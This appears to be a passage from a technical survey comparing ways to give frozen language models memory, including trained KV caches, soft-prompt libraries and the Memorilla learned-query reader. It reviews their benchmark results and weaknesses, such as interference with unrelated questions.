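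Cartridges also compares the cache with a LoRA adapter that stores the same knowledge, trained on the same kind of data and matched in memory. On MTOB, with about 0.6 GB each, the cache scored 4.5 chrF points higher. Cartridges then measures forgetting on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and unlike SoftPrompt it keeps the stored knowledge loaded during the test. The MMLU score fell from 54.7 to 45.3 as the adapter grew from 0.15 GB to 1.06 GB, but only from 54.7 to 54.3 as the cache grew from 0.15 GB to 0.96 GB.

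These MMLU results compare large caches with small ones, so they would not show any damage that the smallest cache had already done to the rest of the model. They suggest that a trained cache does almost no harm, but later work with other models found much more.

The method's main drawback is the compute needed for training. Training one good cache for an 8B model takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, far more compute than reading the document once, so the method is worthwhile only when users ask many questions about it.

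### One cache per document

A company with thousands of documents needs many caches, or one very large one. The 2025 study trained separate caches on the annual reports of four companies, joined two caches end to end without further training, and asked questions that needed both reports. The model predicted the correct answers better with the pair than with one cache alone, or with as much of the two reports as would fit in its context window.

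Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, tried this with more documents and got a very different result. Using Qwen3-8B, they trained one cache for each of 20 patient records in LongHealth, compressing each record 20-fold. The model answered 73.6% of questions correctly with only the right patient's cache loaded, but 26.0% with all 20 loaded. That is close to the 20% expected from guessing and below the 37.5% it scored with no record at all. They write that nobody had explicitly tested combining separately trained caches, which overlooks the annual-report experiment. Both results can be true, because two caches may interfere far less than twenty, and the annual-report experiment compared against truncated text, which is a weak baseline.

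The solution is to load several caches together during part of the training. In a quarter of the examples, the student runs with the relevant cache and a random selection of others, while the teacher is still given the relevant chunk of text. The loss then falls only if the model can find the right cache among distractors. Gradients and optimiser state increase the memory needed for a 1,000-token Qwen3-8B cache from 141 MiB to about 551 MiB, so the software keeps only some of the caches on the GPU and loads the others in turn from ordinary memory or disk.

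| Training, 20 patient records | Right cache only | All 20 caches loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Each cache alone | 73.6 | 26.0 |
| With distractors, 10 caches on the GPU at a time | 78.9 | 56.4 |
| With distractors, all 20 on the GPU | 79.0 | 77.8 |

Joint training almost completely fixes the collapse, but only if the model has trained with about as many caches as it will later handle. Adding a document to a collection may therefore require more than training one new cache, although Hardalov and colleagues suggest using retrieval to keep the number of loaded caches small.

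*Cartridges* also measures how far different kinds of document can be compressed. The scores below are out of 100, on a measure suited to each task. In the runs with a cache, the right one was already loaded.

| Documents | Nothing loaded | Full text | 5× smaller | 20× smaller | 100× smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 37.5 | 87.4 | 79.9 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| Stories and articles | 43.6 | 82.5 | 78.5 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
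| Research papers | 19.2 | 56.7 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 53.1 |
| Earnings reports with tables | 2.9 | 66.8 | 57.9 | 45.0 | 23.0 |
| IBM technical support notes | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 74.7 |

Performance on support notes did not drop at 100 times compression. On patient records it fell by about seven points at first, then little more as compression increased. Earnings reports did worst, because a question about them may need any number in a table, and a short cache has room for only some of them. Prose is easier to compress, since much of it is predictable and the model's original training data may have included some of the stories and papers.

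Splitting the token budget into a separate cache for each document also helps. One shared cache of 28,672 tokens for all the patient records scored 72.6, while separate caches totalling about 23,600 tokens scored 80.1. On earnings reports, the best shared cache scored 14.1, while separate caches of about the same total size scored 45.0. However, the separate caches had an advantage in these tests, because the right one had already been selected for each question.

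In practice, software has to choose which caches to load. Hardalov and colleagues used ordinary text retrieval to find the ten most relevant passages, then loaded the caches of their source documents. On patient records this matched the best text retrieval at 75.4%, using 2,673 tokens instead of 9,860. With caches compressed 100 times, it scored 76.5% using 566 tokens. Text retrieval did better on the support notes (73.2 to 71.0), where the answer is often an exact phrase.

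When a random selection of the jointly trained caches was loaded, the model correctly answered 27–31% of the questions whose own record was missing. This is again below the 37.5% it scored with nothing loaded, so loading the wrong patients' caches was worse than loading none, which matters for safety in everyday use.

### Questions that have nothing to do with the document

*Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, traced this problem to the training objective. Every exchange in self-study comes from the document, so the loss rewards a cache for helping with questions about the document but does not penalise it for disturbing other answers.

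They state two requirements, where q is a question, d the document, Z the cache, and "diff" any measure of the distance between two distributions, such as the KL divergence:

R⁺(Z) = average over questions about d of diff( p( · | d, q ; θ ), p( · | Z, q ; θ ) )

R⁻(Z) = average over all other questions of diff( p( · | q ; θ ), p( · | Z, q ; θ ) )

When R⁺ is small, the model answers questions about the document as if it had read the full text, and when R⁻ is small, it answers everything else as if nothing were loaded. Self-study reduces R⁺ but does not control R⁻. Even the full text of an irrelevant document disturbs a model somewhat, so Laguna and colleagues ask at minimum that the cache not disturb it much more than the full text would.

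Attention shows how a cache can fail the second requirement. In the worked example earlier, the added fourth row took 83% of the weight when the query was (2, 0, 2, 0). With the query (0, 2, 0, 2), the same row would get only about 8%, so it would hardly affect the output. Keys from real text also tend to receive little weight from unrelated queries, but self-study does not require a trained cache to have this property.

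To measure both sides, they built caches for four sets of documents and scored the models on four axes:

- Context fidelity, the quality of answers about the stored document. The documents were patient records, research papers, the Kalamang grammar book and a set of shorter narratives.
- General knowledge, on 1,500 exam questions from two versions of MMLU.
- Instruction following, on the 541 prompts of IFEval, which set conditions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas.
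- Context interference, the share of answers to the exam questions in which the model invents a quotation from the document or treats the document as the source of the answer. A second language model judges this from the written reasoning, and two other judge models gave the same ordering of methods.

For the last three axes, the model always had an irrelevant document's cache loaded. On Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models of about 4 billion weights, trained caches were much better than the alternatives on questions about long documents, and worse on everything else. They lowered performance on general knowledge and instruction following, and caused more interference than the full, uncompressed document. Eviction methods, which read the whole document and then discard most of its original keys and values, lost much of the document but stayed close to the model with no document loaded on unrelated questions.

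Laguna and colleagues plot most of these losses as curves, and their clearest numbers come from a test of whether the model says when information is missing. They asked 50 questions per dataset about other documents from the same field, such as a different patient's record, which the loaded cache could not answer. The models said the information was missing in 36–98% of cases when given the full text of the wrong document, no document, or a cache cut down by eviction, but in at most 10% when given a trained cache. Accuracy doesn't explain the gap, since the trained caches also abstained far less than an eviction method that was about as accurate.

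Some answers show how the interference works. With the patient records loaded, a model asked for the Dalai Lama's year of birth cited the record for the answer 1955, but the correct year is 1935. Asked for a short biography of "John Doe", it wrote about a man with pancreatic cancer, and the answer passed IFEval because it contained no commas and had the required formatting. Another model, with the research papers loaded, answered a physics question correctly but supported the answer with a quotation that appears in none of the papers. Accuracy scores therefore understate the harm, because contaminated answers can count as correct.

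Training for longer did not restore the lost abilities, and a larger cache did not reliably help. Adding an instruction to use the document only when relevant reduced interference in some cases but did not return the model to its normal behaviour. The trained cache also damaged unrelated answers on shorter narratives of about 4,000 to 7,000 tokens, where eviction or even a plain text summary could match it.

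### Two repairs and what they cost

Data mixing adds the missing half of the objective during training. Laguna and colleagues mixed ordinary questions and answers from Dolci-Instruct-SFT, a public collection for training assistants, with the questions about the document. For the ordinary examples, the teacher is the frozen model with nothing loaded, so training penalises the cache whenever it changes one of those answers. The rest of the recipe stays the same.

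Making general data 1% of the answer tokens used in training substantially reduced the damage, and the researchers settled on 5% as a practical compromise. Larger shares start to reduce accuracy on the document, and a cache trained only on general data never learns the document. For the same number of training steps, mixing takes about as much compute as the original method, and it adds none at run time. Because the cache is present for every question, it can still interfere with requests unlike anything in the mixture.

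The other repair leaves the trained cache alone and decides, question by question, whether to load it:

1. Before any user arrives, run a sample of the self-study questions through the frozen model with no cache, average each question's internal vectors at layer 18, and store the results.
2. Do the same with each new question, and compute its average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) to the ten nearest stored questions.
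3. If the score reaches a threshold, load the cache and read the question again with it. If not, answer from the frozen model alone.

The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of held-out general questions would wrongly trigger the cache. On the test questions, this nearest-neighbour router loaded the cache for over 90% of questions about the document and left it out for over 90% of unrelated ones. The model's scores on unrelated questions were close to its scores with no cache loaded, and it kept most of its accuracy on questions about the document.

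For a rejected question, the only extra computation is the similarity search, because the model has already processed the question and can continue from there. The model has to process an accepted question again with the cache, which takes little time if the question is short and the answer long. A small separate embedding model can make the decision beforehand, which avoids processing the question twice, and it performed competitively in the tests.

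When the router rejects a question, the model runs without the cache, which gives the same guarantee as leaving out SoftPrompt's tokens. But if the router rejects a relevant question, the model answers without ever having seen the document, and a question that needs both the document and general knowledge still runs with the cache and its side effects. Questions about the wrong patient are likely to be even harder to route. The router learned its threshold from general questions, and a question about another patient's surgery probably resembles the stored questions closely enough to pass, which would bring back the invented answers from the abstention test. To prevent this, the system would need to check which patient a question is about, as well as whether it is about medicine.

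## A library of soft prompts looked up by similarity

The router for trained caches decides whether to load one memory. A system that keeps hundreds of small memories for one frozen model also has to decide which one to load. The usual design files each memory under a key, a vector that stands for the inputs the memory suits. When a new input x arrives, the software computes a query vector q(x), compares it with the keys k₁, k₂, … and loads the soft prompt whose key matches best:

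i* = argmaxᵢ cos( q(x), kᵢ ), where cos(a, b) = a·b / ( |a| |b| )

Here a·b is the dot product, |a| is the length of a, and argmax returns the index with the highest score. Suppose the library holds three soft prompts for mathematics and the query is (2, 1, 2), which has length 3.

| Soft prompt | Key | Length of key | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 8 | 0.89 |
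| Probability | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 11 | 0.73 |
| Algebra | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |

The software loads the geometry prompt and puts it in front of the question. The probability key has the largest dot product only because it is a longer vector, and dividing by the lengths removes that advantage. Attention would have blended all three rows, whereas this rule loads only one prompt. It always loads one, even for an unrelated question, because some key is always the nearest. The score measures how closely the new question resembles whatever the key represents, not how much the prompt will improve the answer, and the evidence that the two are related is weaker than the design suggests.

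### Learning to Prompt

*Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used such a library for continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks in order and can't go back to earlier data. One of its tests splits CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into tasks with different classes. After the last task, the model has to sort test images into all 100 classes without being told which task each image belongs to.

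They froze an image transformer and gave it a pool of ten soft prompts. Each prompt has five vectors of 768 numbers, and its key has another 768, so the pool holds 46,080 trained numbers, about 0.05% of the model's size. The query is the frozen model's own output vector for the image, which means that every image goes through the model twice, once to find its prompts and once to use them. The software loads the five best matches. Training then adjusts the prompts, the keys and a small classifier on top of the model to minimise

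classification loss + λ Σ ( 1 − cos( q(x), kᵢ ) )

where the sum runs over the five selected keys and λ is 0.5. The second term pulls each selected key towards the images that selected it, so that similar images should find the same prompts later.

This method reached 83.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning all the weights on one task after another reached 33.6%, and fine-tuning on all the data at once, which continual learning doesn't allow, reached 90.9%. Methods that kept ten old images per class for retraining reached at most 72.2%. The lookup also seemed essential. On a sequence of five very different image datasets, the full method scored 81.1%, and replacing the pool with a single shared prompt lowered this to 52.0%.

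### Does the lookup do anything?

*Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2024) measured how similar the prompts loaded for each test image were to the average over all images, on a scale where 100 means that every image gets the same prompt. The score rose from below 30 before training to 96.9 after training on CIFAR-100, by which point the prompts in the pool were nearly identical.

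They then removed the lookup and gave every image the same prompts. Accuracy rose slightly, from 85.0% to 86.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 68.4% to 69.4% on ImageNet-R, another set of object images, though both gains are about as large as the variation between runs. Computing better queries, with a model they had already fine-tuned on all the tasks, lowered accuracy slightly on both datasets. A single trained vector of 768 numbers averaged 69.4% across nine benchmarks, against 65.8% for the pool of 46,080 numbers. They argue that prompts work in continual learning mainly because prompts have so few trainable numbers, which limits how much the model can change and therefore how much it can forget.

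The nine benchmarks don't include the five-dataset sequence, which produced the drop from 81.1% to 52.0%, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Wang and colleagues had noticed that the CIFAR-100 tasks shared nearly all their prompts, while the five datasets used more separate ones. A library may collapse when one prompt suits every task, and the lookup may matter only when the tasks differ a lot.

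Later work on similar tasks mostly supports the critics. Park, Lee and Lee (2026) presented each CIFAR-100 image to a model only once, with no clear boundaries between tasks, in *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* Choosing among ten prompts by similarity gave 82.1%, choosing at random gave 81.9%, and using one prompt gave 82.4%, with a spread between runs of about two points.

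A counter-argument is that the lookup fails because it is inaccurate. In *Multiple Queries with Multiple Keys*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that with ten tasks from ImageNet-R, only 45% of test images got the prompt that training had matched to their task. When they gave the other images the right prompt by hand, accuracy on those images rose from 62.1% to 88.7%. However, choosing the prompt by hand also reveals which task the image comes from, and so which classes are likely. The corrected images were then classified more accurately than those the lookup had matched correctly, which suggests that some of the gain came from this hint. To improve the lookup without hints, Tu and colleagues run the image through the model once with each prompt and compare the results with a separate key for every class. This raised the share of correct matches by up to 33 points, but the computation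 required grows with the size of the library.

A library for a language model has a similar gap between the prompt the search finds and the best one available. Ye, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Enhancing Zero-Shot Performance of Instruction Following Model*, trained 230 soft prompts for T0, a frozen model with 3 billion weights, and stored each one with 100 of its training examples. For a new task, their software finds the stored examples nearest to some sample questions and loads the soft prompt that appears most often among them. Average accuracy on 11 unfamiliar datasets rose from 51.2% to 53.2%. Picking the best candidate by looking at the results would have given 55.6%, so the search achieved a little under half of the possible gain.

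The most useful prompts often came from tasks with a similar answer format rather than a similar subject. On two datasets with yes/no answers, a soft prompt trained to classify sentiment with yes/no answers did better than prompts from tasks closer in content.

### Learning a memory from one problem

In the libraries so far, people supplied the tasks and the correct answers. Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026), in *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, a study from Toyota Motor Europe, build a library from problems that the model meets in use, without correct answers. For each problem, the procedure is:

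1. Start a soft prompt of 20 vectors from the token embeddings of the problem.
2. Have the frozen model write eight solutions with the soft prompt loaded, and treat the most common final answer as correct.
3. Give each solution a reward of 1 if it reached that answer and 0 if it didn't, and adjust the 20 vectors to make the rewarded solutions more probable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps ten times in all, then store the vectors.

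The adjustment uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each solution's reward with the group average. If five of the eight solutions agree, the average reward is 0.625, so those five get +0.375 each and the other three −0.625. The standard formula also divides these numbers by their standard deviation, which doesn't change their signs. If all eight agree, every number is zero and the rewards don't change the vectors. If the five agree on a wrong answer, training reinforces the mistake, so the library will contain some bad memories.

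The key for a memory is the average of its 20 vectors, and the query is the average of the new problem's token embeddings. A second version of the search compares the attention queries for the new problem with the keys that the memory produces at each layer of the model, then averages the similarities over all layers. Both versions load the single best match.

The matched memory may not help, so the system answers each problem twice, once with the memory and once without. If the two answers differ, a separate model with about 7 billion weights picks one. Other researchers trained that model to score steps of mathematical reasoning. The system builds a memory from the problem only after choosing an answer, so no problem benefits from its own memory.

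### Results on competition mathematics

Dorovatas and colleagues tested two small models, the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B and the math-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used 500 problems from the MATH benchmark (MATH500) and two sets from American school competitions, AMC23 with 40 problems and AIME24 with 30. One problem therefore changes accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on AMC23 and 3.3 on AIME24.

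The offline experiments used no search. A memory was trained on each of many test problems and tried on other problems, and the best one was reported. On AMC23 the best memory raised Qwen from 50% to 65%, against 62.5% for training the whole model on the whole set. But the best of 40 memories, chosen by its test score, will look good partly by luck, and its lead over full training is one problem. On MATH500 the memories were chosen using small subsets before the full set was run, which is a fairer test. Qwen rose from 67% to 73.4%, while Llama stayed at 45%.

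If Llama had always used the better of its two answers to each problem, with and without the memory, it would have scored 55.4%. The memory therefore corrected about one problem in ten and made about as many wrong, and these changes largely cancel in the overall score. When one of the five best memories changed whether an AMC23 answer was correct, it made a right answer wrong about a fifth of the time. The two best memories also helped with partly different problems, which is the main argument for having a library and searching it.

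The study's strongest results come from its online experiments, in which the model receives problems one at a time and uses the full system. On MATH500, Llama's accuracy rose from 45% to about 51% and Qwen's from 67% to about 72.5%. Training the whole model on the whole set, even with the correct answers, gave only 47% and 68%.

The results on the smaller sets need more careful interpretation because the full system also gets a second attempt and a judge. Dorovatas and colleagues ran a control in which the model answers twice without memory and the same judge picks between the answers.

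| Accuracy, % | Llama, AMC23 | Llama, AIME24 | Qwen, AMC23 | Qwen, AIME24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20 | 3.3 | 50 | 10 | 20.8 |
| Two attempts and judge, no memory | 25 | 4.2 | 57 | 16 | 25.6 |
| Memory by input embeddings, and judge | 26 | 6.7 | 56 | 12 | 25.2 |
| Memory by attention keys, and judge | 23.3 | 7.8 | 62.5 | 13 | 26.7 |

They conclude that the control lags behind their method on average. It trails one version by about one point and slightly beats the other, so nearly all of the improvement on these two sets could come from the second attempt and the judge. (The control's table also gives Qwen 55% on AMC23 for a single attempt, not 50%.) They report no such control for MATH500, so it is unclear how much of the five or six points there comes from the memories. They also report no run that loads a random memory, which would show whether the search adds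 anything.

The trained memories compare more favourably with text. Storing past solutions as text and showing the model the most similar one raised Llama's scores by a point or two on MATH500 and AMC23, but lowered Qwen's on AMC23 from 50% to 38.3%. A method that saves the KV cache of past solutions also lowered Qwen's score on AMC23, though on AIME24 it scored 16.7%, better than either version of the trained memories.

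Dorovatas and colleagues also tested memories built from AIME24 on AMC23, and the reverse. They report consistent gains over the model without memories, so the memories aren't tied to the set they came from. This is limited evidence of transfer, though, because the model is the same and both sets are competition mathematics from the same family of American contests. The baseline is a single attempt, so a second attempt and a judge could account for some of the gain here too.

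### Soft prompts against LoRA memories

The same training can produce a small LoRA adapter for each problem instead of a soft prompt. A soft prompt has 0.07 to 0.08 million trained numbers and a rank-16 adapter has 40 to 42 million. At 16 bits per number, a library of 500 memories therefore takes about 80 MB as soft prompts or about 42 GB as adapters. In the timings reported by Dorovatas and colleagues, soft prompts trained faster on Qwen, at 48 seconds per step against 91 for adapters, but slower on Llama, at 140 seconds against 70. Their text nevertheless says that soft prompts train faster. Ten steps on one problem take about 8 minutes for a Qwen soft prompt and 23 minutes for a Llama one.

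In the online test, the models scored exactly the same with the LoRA library as without memories, on both AMC23 and AIME24. The search was at least partly responsible. With Qwen on AMC23, three adapters accounted for about 72% of all retrievals. The most frequently retrieved, with 36%, had made no difference in the offline test, the next had helped with one problem, and the third had lowered the score.

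Dorovatas and colleagues argue that soft prompts avoid this trouble because the trained vectors lie in the same space as the search keys, whereas an adapter's key comes from the model's activations on the original problem. That may be right, but a soft prompt starts from the problem's own embeddings, and ten training steps probably leave its average close to them. In that case, the search in effect matches both kinds of memory by the original problem. The study doesn't report which soft prompts the search picked, so it may pick a few unhelpful ones just as often.

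### Similar is not the same as useful

*MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this mismatch directly for text memories, using a frozen agent that carries out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The researchers reset the simulation to the same moment, let the agent act with and without one memory, and compared how well it did. Across 1,041 comparisons, 86.9% of the memories made no measurable difference. A memory's similarity to the current situation had almost no correlation with its measured benefit (−0.011). On average, memories helped about six times as much just after the agent had failed at something as at other times.

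Guo and colleagues then trained a small statistical model on these comparisons to predict how much a memory would help. Candidate memories are still found by similarity, but those that go into the prompt are chosen by predicted benefit. With room for 500 tokens of memory, the agent completed 86.6% of 134 new tasks, compared with 65.7% when an ordinary keyword search chose the memories. Guo and colleagues adopted the variant that scored 86.6% after it beat their original design on the same tasks, but the original's 84.3% was also well above keyword search. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, keyword search did marginally better. The predictions correlated only weakly (0.22) with the measured benefit.

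Similarity also misses memories whose connection to the question depends on general knowledge. An assistant asked for a satay recipe should recall the user's peanut allergy, although the request and the stored memory may have no words in common. *Jetriever* (2026) cites InMind, a benchmark of 125 such cases. GPT-5-mini scored 84% when it had the right memory in its prompt, and at most 16% when a memory system had to find it. *Jetriever* argues for examining every stored memory, because a store is finite while the possible links between a question and a memory are not. For a library of soft prompts, that would mean something like the method of Tu and colleagues, with one model run per memory, or 500 runs per question for a library of 500.

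## Document embeddings read through learned queries: Memorilla

Cartridges and soft-prompt libraries need new training for every document or problem they store. Training one small network once may take less compute. A ready-made embedding model turns each document into a vector, as in text retrieval. The network then learns to gather the information relevant to a question from all the vectors into a fixed number of new vectors for the frozen model. Adding a document takes one pass through the embedding model and no training.

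### Learned queries

A learned-query reader uses trained vectors as its attention queries, like the vectors of a soft prompt, whereas ordinary attention computes its queries from the text the model is reading. Each query attends to the whole input and returns one vector, so 16 queries return 16 vectors however long the input is.

The idea comes from models that process images and other large inputs. The Perceiver (2021) used a small set of learned vectors to read inputs too large for ordinary attention. In 2022, DeepMind's Flamingo used a version called the Perceiver Resampler to reduce images and video to a fixed number of vectors for a frozen language model. In 2023, Salesforce's BLIP-2 put a similar module, the Q-Former, between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model.

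Memorilla, which researchers at Stanford and five other institutions published in October 2026, applies the method to collections of documents. Its frozen encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, turns each piece of text, such as a conversation or a paragraph, into 2,560 numbers. A user's 200 conversations, about 50,000 tokens, take up 1 MB in this form, while their KV cache would take 6.9 GiB in Qwen3-8B, the frozen model that answers the questions.

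The reader, which *Memorilla* calls the memory module, has 194 million trained parameters and starts from 16 learned queries. It first combines each query with an embedding of the question. The combined queries then attend, in two layers, to the vectors of all the documents, and a final matrix converts each result to the 4,096 dimensions of a Qwen3-8B token embedding. The 16 resulting vectors, or memory tokens, go in front of the question, and the frozen model never receives the documents' text.

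Suppose a user asks for lunch ideas, and one query scores 3 against a conversation in which the user mentioned eating plant-based food, 2 against one about running before work, and 0 against one about a weekend trip. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 71%, 26% and 4%, so one memory token mixes the diet with the running. A nearest-match search that returned one conversation would find only the diet. However, a weighted average of vectors blurs details, such as the exact name of a restaurant.

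Memorilla and SoftPrompt use the same loss, computed only on the tokens of the correct answer. SoftPrompt trains the input vectors directly, whereas Memorilla trains a network that produces them, so the network can also produce vectors for documents that were not in its training data.

The reader first learned to reconstruct paraphrased Wikipedia passages (2.0 million examples), then to answer questions and write summaries from ten public collections (1.3 million). Finally, it trained on the training portions of the eight benchmarks used to test it, with extra rounds for the first two benchmarks in the table below.

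### Results on eight benchmarks

The researchers compared Memorilla with several other ways of supplying the same documents to the same frozen model. The simplest puts all the text in the prompt. LLMLingua-2 first deletes the less informative words. MemoRAG has a second model read the whole collection and write clues, then uses those clues to search for passages. xRAG finds the single closest passage and converts its embedding into one input vector.

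| Benchmark | Test items | All text in prompt | Best alternative | Memorilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem-v2, answers that suit a user | 5,000 | 27.9 | 30.9 (xRAG) | 44.6 |
| PersonalizationV4, the same with invented users | 4,237 | 59.1 | 67.9 (MemoRAG) | 66.7 |
| FactKG, checking claims against a database | 9,041 | 80.4 | 80.4 (all text) | 84.3 |
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | 500 | 52.6 | 56.6 (MemoRAG) | 57.0 |
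| NarrativeQA, questions about books and films | 10,557 | 18.0 | 20.5 (MemoRAG) | 19.3 |
| PubMedQA, medical research questions | 100 | 67.0 | 69.0 (LLMLingua-2) | 59.0 |
| LaMP-4, headlines in a writer's style | 1,925 | 14.2 | 16.1 (xRAG) | 18.2 |
| LaMP-7, tweets in a user's style | 1,500 | 43.7 | 46.8 (xRAG) | 48.4 |

The scores for NarrativeQA and the two LaMP sets measure word overlap with a reference text, and the rest are percentages of correct answers. Memorilla is best on five of the eight datasets. Its lead on TriviaQA is two questions out of 500, effectively a tie, but its 3.9-point lead on FactKG is about 350 claims, too large to be chance. On FactKG, Memorilla also gave the model only 1/108 as many tokens as the full text.

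Memorilla did badly on PubMedQA, but the test had only 100 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Each question's source is one abstract of about 324 tokens, so condensing it saves little and discards figures the answer may depend on. The *Memorilla* project page reports a similar split within NarrativeQA, where text retrieval did better on "who" and "which" questions and Memorilla gained most on "why" and "how" questions.

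Memorilla and xRAG are the only methods in the table that were trained on each benchmark's own training questions, and xRAG is the best alternative on three of the five benchmarks that Memorilla won. Some of Memorilla's lead may therefore come from training on questions like those in the test rather than from better memory.

### How much the documents contribute

This is clearest on FactKG. The researchers replaced every document vector with random noise and reran the test, using readers they had trained from scratch for a smaller frozen model, Qwen3-4B. Accuracy fell from 82.6% to 76.6%, still above the 66.0% that Qwen3-8B got with no documents and no reader. The comparison is rough because the two frozen models differ, but training on 86,000 labelled claims seems to have helped more than the documents did.

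Memorilla and text retrieval both lean towards answering "false", and true claims make up 89.5% of the claims that both get wrong. Practice could help by shifting the model's threshold for calling a claim true, which may be why Memorilla beat a model that had every relevant fact in its prompt.

In one variant, the learned queries had no access to the question. This variant scored 78.7% on FactKG, and replacing its documents with noise changed the score by 0.04 points. It had learned to ignore the documents and was in effect an ordinary soft prompt.

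Seeing the question mattered even more on PersonaMem-v2, where the researchers compared several ways of reducing a user's history to 16 vectors:

| How the 16 vectors are made | Trained numbers | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all documents, copied 16 times | 7 million | 28.9 |
| Averages of 16 consecutive groups of documents | 190 million | 31.1 |
| The 16 documents most similar to the question | 190 million | 33.9 |
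| Learned queries that don't see the question | 269 million | 34.7 |
| Q-Former, with the question | 269 million | 43.3 |
| Memorilla | 190 million | 44.0 |

Without the question, learned queries score barely higher than picking the 16 nearest documents. Adding the question raises the score by about nine points. The difference between Memorilla and the Q-Former here is small enough that it could be due to chance, though on FactKG Memorilla scored 82.6% and the Q-Former 80.5%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the Q-Former's design, which image models were already using in 2023.

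To test whether training alone could explain the results, the researchers also trained rank-130 LoRA adapters on the same benchmark questions, without documents. Memorilla scored higher on the main measure of all eight benchmarks, though the researchers say the gaps on PubMedQA and LaMP-7 are within noise. The adapters had more trained parameters (268 million), but they ran on the 4B model while Memorilla ran on the 8B one, so some of Memorilla's advantage may come from the larger model.

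The researchers then replaced the encoder with one twice the size, from the same Qwen family, and retrained the reader. No score moved by more than 1.3 points except on PubMedQA, which gained three points, or three questions. A better encoder of the same kind evidently doesn't recover the lost details. The document vectors can be reused with a different answering model, but each model needs its own reader.

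### Eight vectors for a game-playing agent

The researchers also tested Memorilla on TextWorld, a set of text adventure games in which an agent explores up to 65 rooms and has at most 50 turns to finish a quest. The agent was a frozen Qwen3-4B. After each turn, the encoder embedded what had happened, and the reader condensed all past turns into eight memory tokens. The full history also stayed in the prompt as text, so the tokens gave the agent no new information. The researchers trained the reader from scratch with GRPO, using the game's score as the reward.

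Adding the trained memory to the text history raised average success from 18.6% to 24.2%. It also raised the share of games that the agent won at least once in three attempts from 25.0% to 37.5%. An untrained reader lowered both, to 15.3% and 22.5%, so adding vectors alone doesn't help. *Memorilla* reports that the trained memory helped the agent stop walking in circles between rooms it had already visited.

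This evidence is thin. The test used 40 games, only 30 of them distinct, with three attempts at each. Average success rose by about seven attempts in 120, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would often produce. The researchers also didn't train a fixed soft prompt of eight vectors on the same rewards. It might have taught the agent to avoid loops just as well, in which case the gain would have little to do with remembering.

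### Why frozen models ignore injected vectors

Memorilla's memory tokens enter where the frozen model expects input, and millions of examples shaped them. Simpler attempts to insert knowledge into a frozen model often fail. Wind (2026), in *Prometheus Mind*, describes a system that stores facts such as a user's profession and adds them to a frozen Qwen3-4B. Four methods of inserting a fact failed before one worked:

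| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the embeddings of the fact's parts and add them to the model's internal vectors | The model ignored the fact |
| Train a network to convert the fact's embeddings into internal vectors | Training converged, but the output didn't change |
| Replace the internal vectors near the last layer with the fact's embeddings | The model repeated one word over and over |
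| Train the whole insertion step on examples | 100% correct on training facts, 0% on held-out facts |

Wind argues that a frozen model has learned to process only the kinds of internal vector that it produces itself, so a vector from elsewhere either has no effect or destabilises the output. Part of the problem is scale, since an added vector of the wrong length can have almost no effect. Qwen3-4B's internal vectors have a length of about 700, while the rows of its output matrix, which turns internal vectors into scores for words, have a length of about 1.

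The method that worked uses the model's output matrix, in which row i is the direction that makes token i likely. To insert the answer "chef", the system scales the row for "chef" to the norm of the model's internal vectors and adds it as the value of one extra key-value pair at layer 35 of 36. It does this only for the first word of the reply, because otherwise the model repeats the word. This method got seven of eight held-out facts right, whereas a network trained to produce the values got all 68 training facts right but none of the held-out ones.

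Eight facts are too few to measure accuracy, but a drop from 68 out of 68 to none out of eight is unlikely to be chance. The trained network had probably memorised which vector went with which training fact. With more data it might have learned a general rule, since Memorilla's reader was trained on over three million examples before the benchmarks and does work on new documents. The frozen model also does little in Wind's solution. Other parts of the system find the answer, and the model only has to output it as a single token, so the current version can't produce "New York".

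### Memories that collapse when they are small

*Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* compares six ways of giving a frozen model, the 3-billion-weight Flan-T5-XL, a memory that updates after every turn of a conversation. After each turn, a fixed rule writes the turn into a bank of vectors, and a small trained part passes the bank back to the model. The model then answers questions about earlier turns without access to their text.

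The measure compares each answer with the answer that the same system gives when its memory is empty. With F for word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, the score is

max( 0, F(memory) − F(empty) ) / ( 1 − F(empty) )

A score of 100% means the memory made every answer perfect. With 64 vectors in the bank, three of the six designs scored almost zero: vectors in front of the encoder's input, extra keys and values in the decoder, and a branch with a trained gate. The other three averaged 9–12%. With 640 vectors, all six worked to some extent, averaging 8–12%. The study concludes that capacity is critical and that a frozen model can use such a memory if the bank is large enough.

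The collapsed designs made the model worse. Without any adapter, its average F was 6.4%, from guesses that happened to share words with the answer. With the three collapsed memories filled, it was roughly zero. Even an empty memory lowered the score by 2.4 to 4.2 points, which the study calls modest but is between a third and two-thirds of the unmodified model's score.

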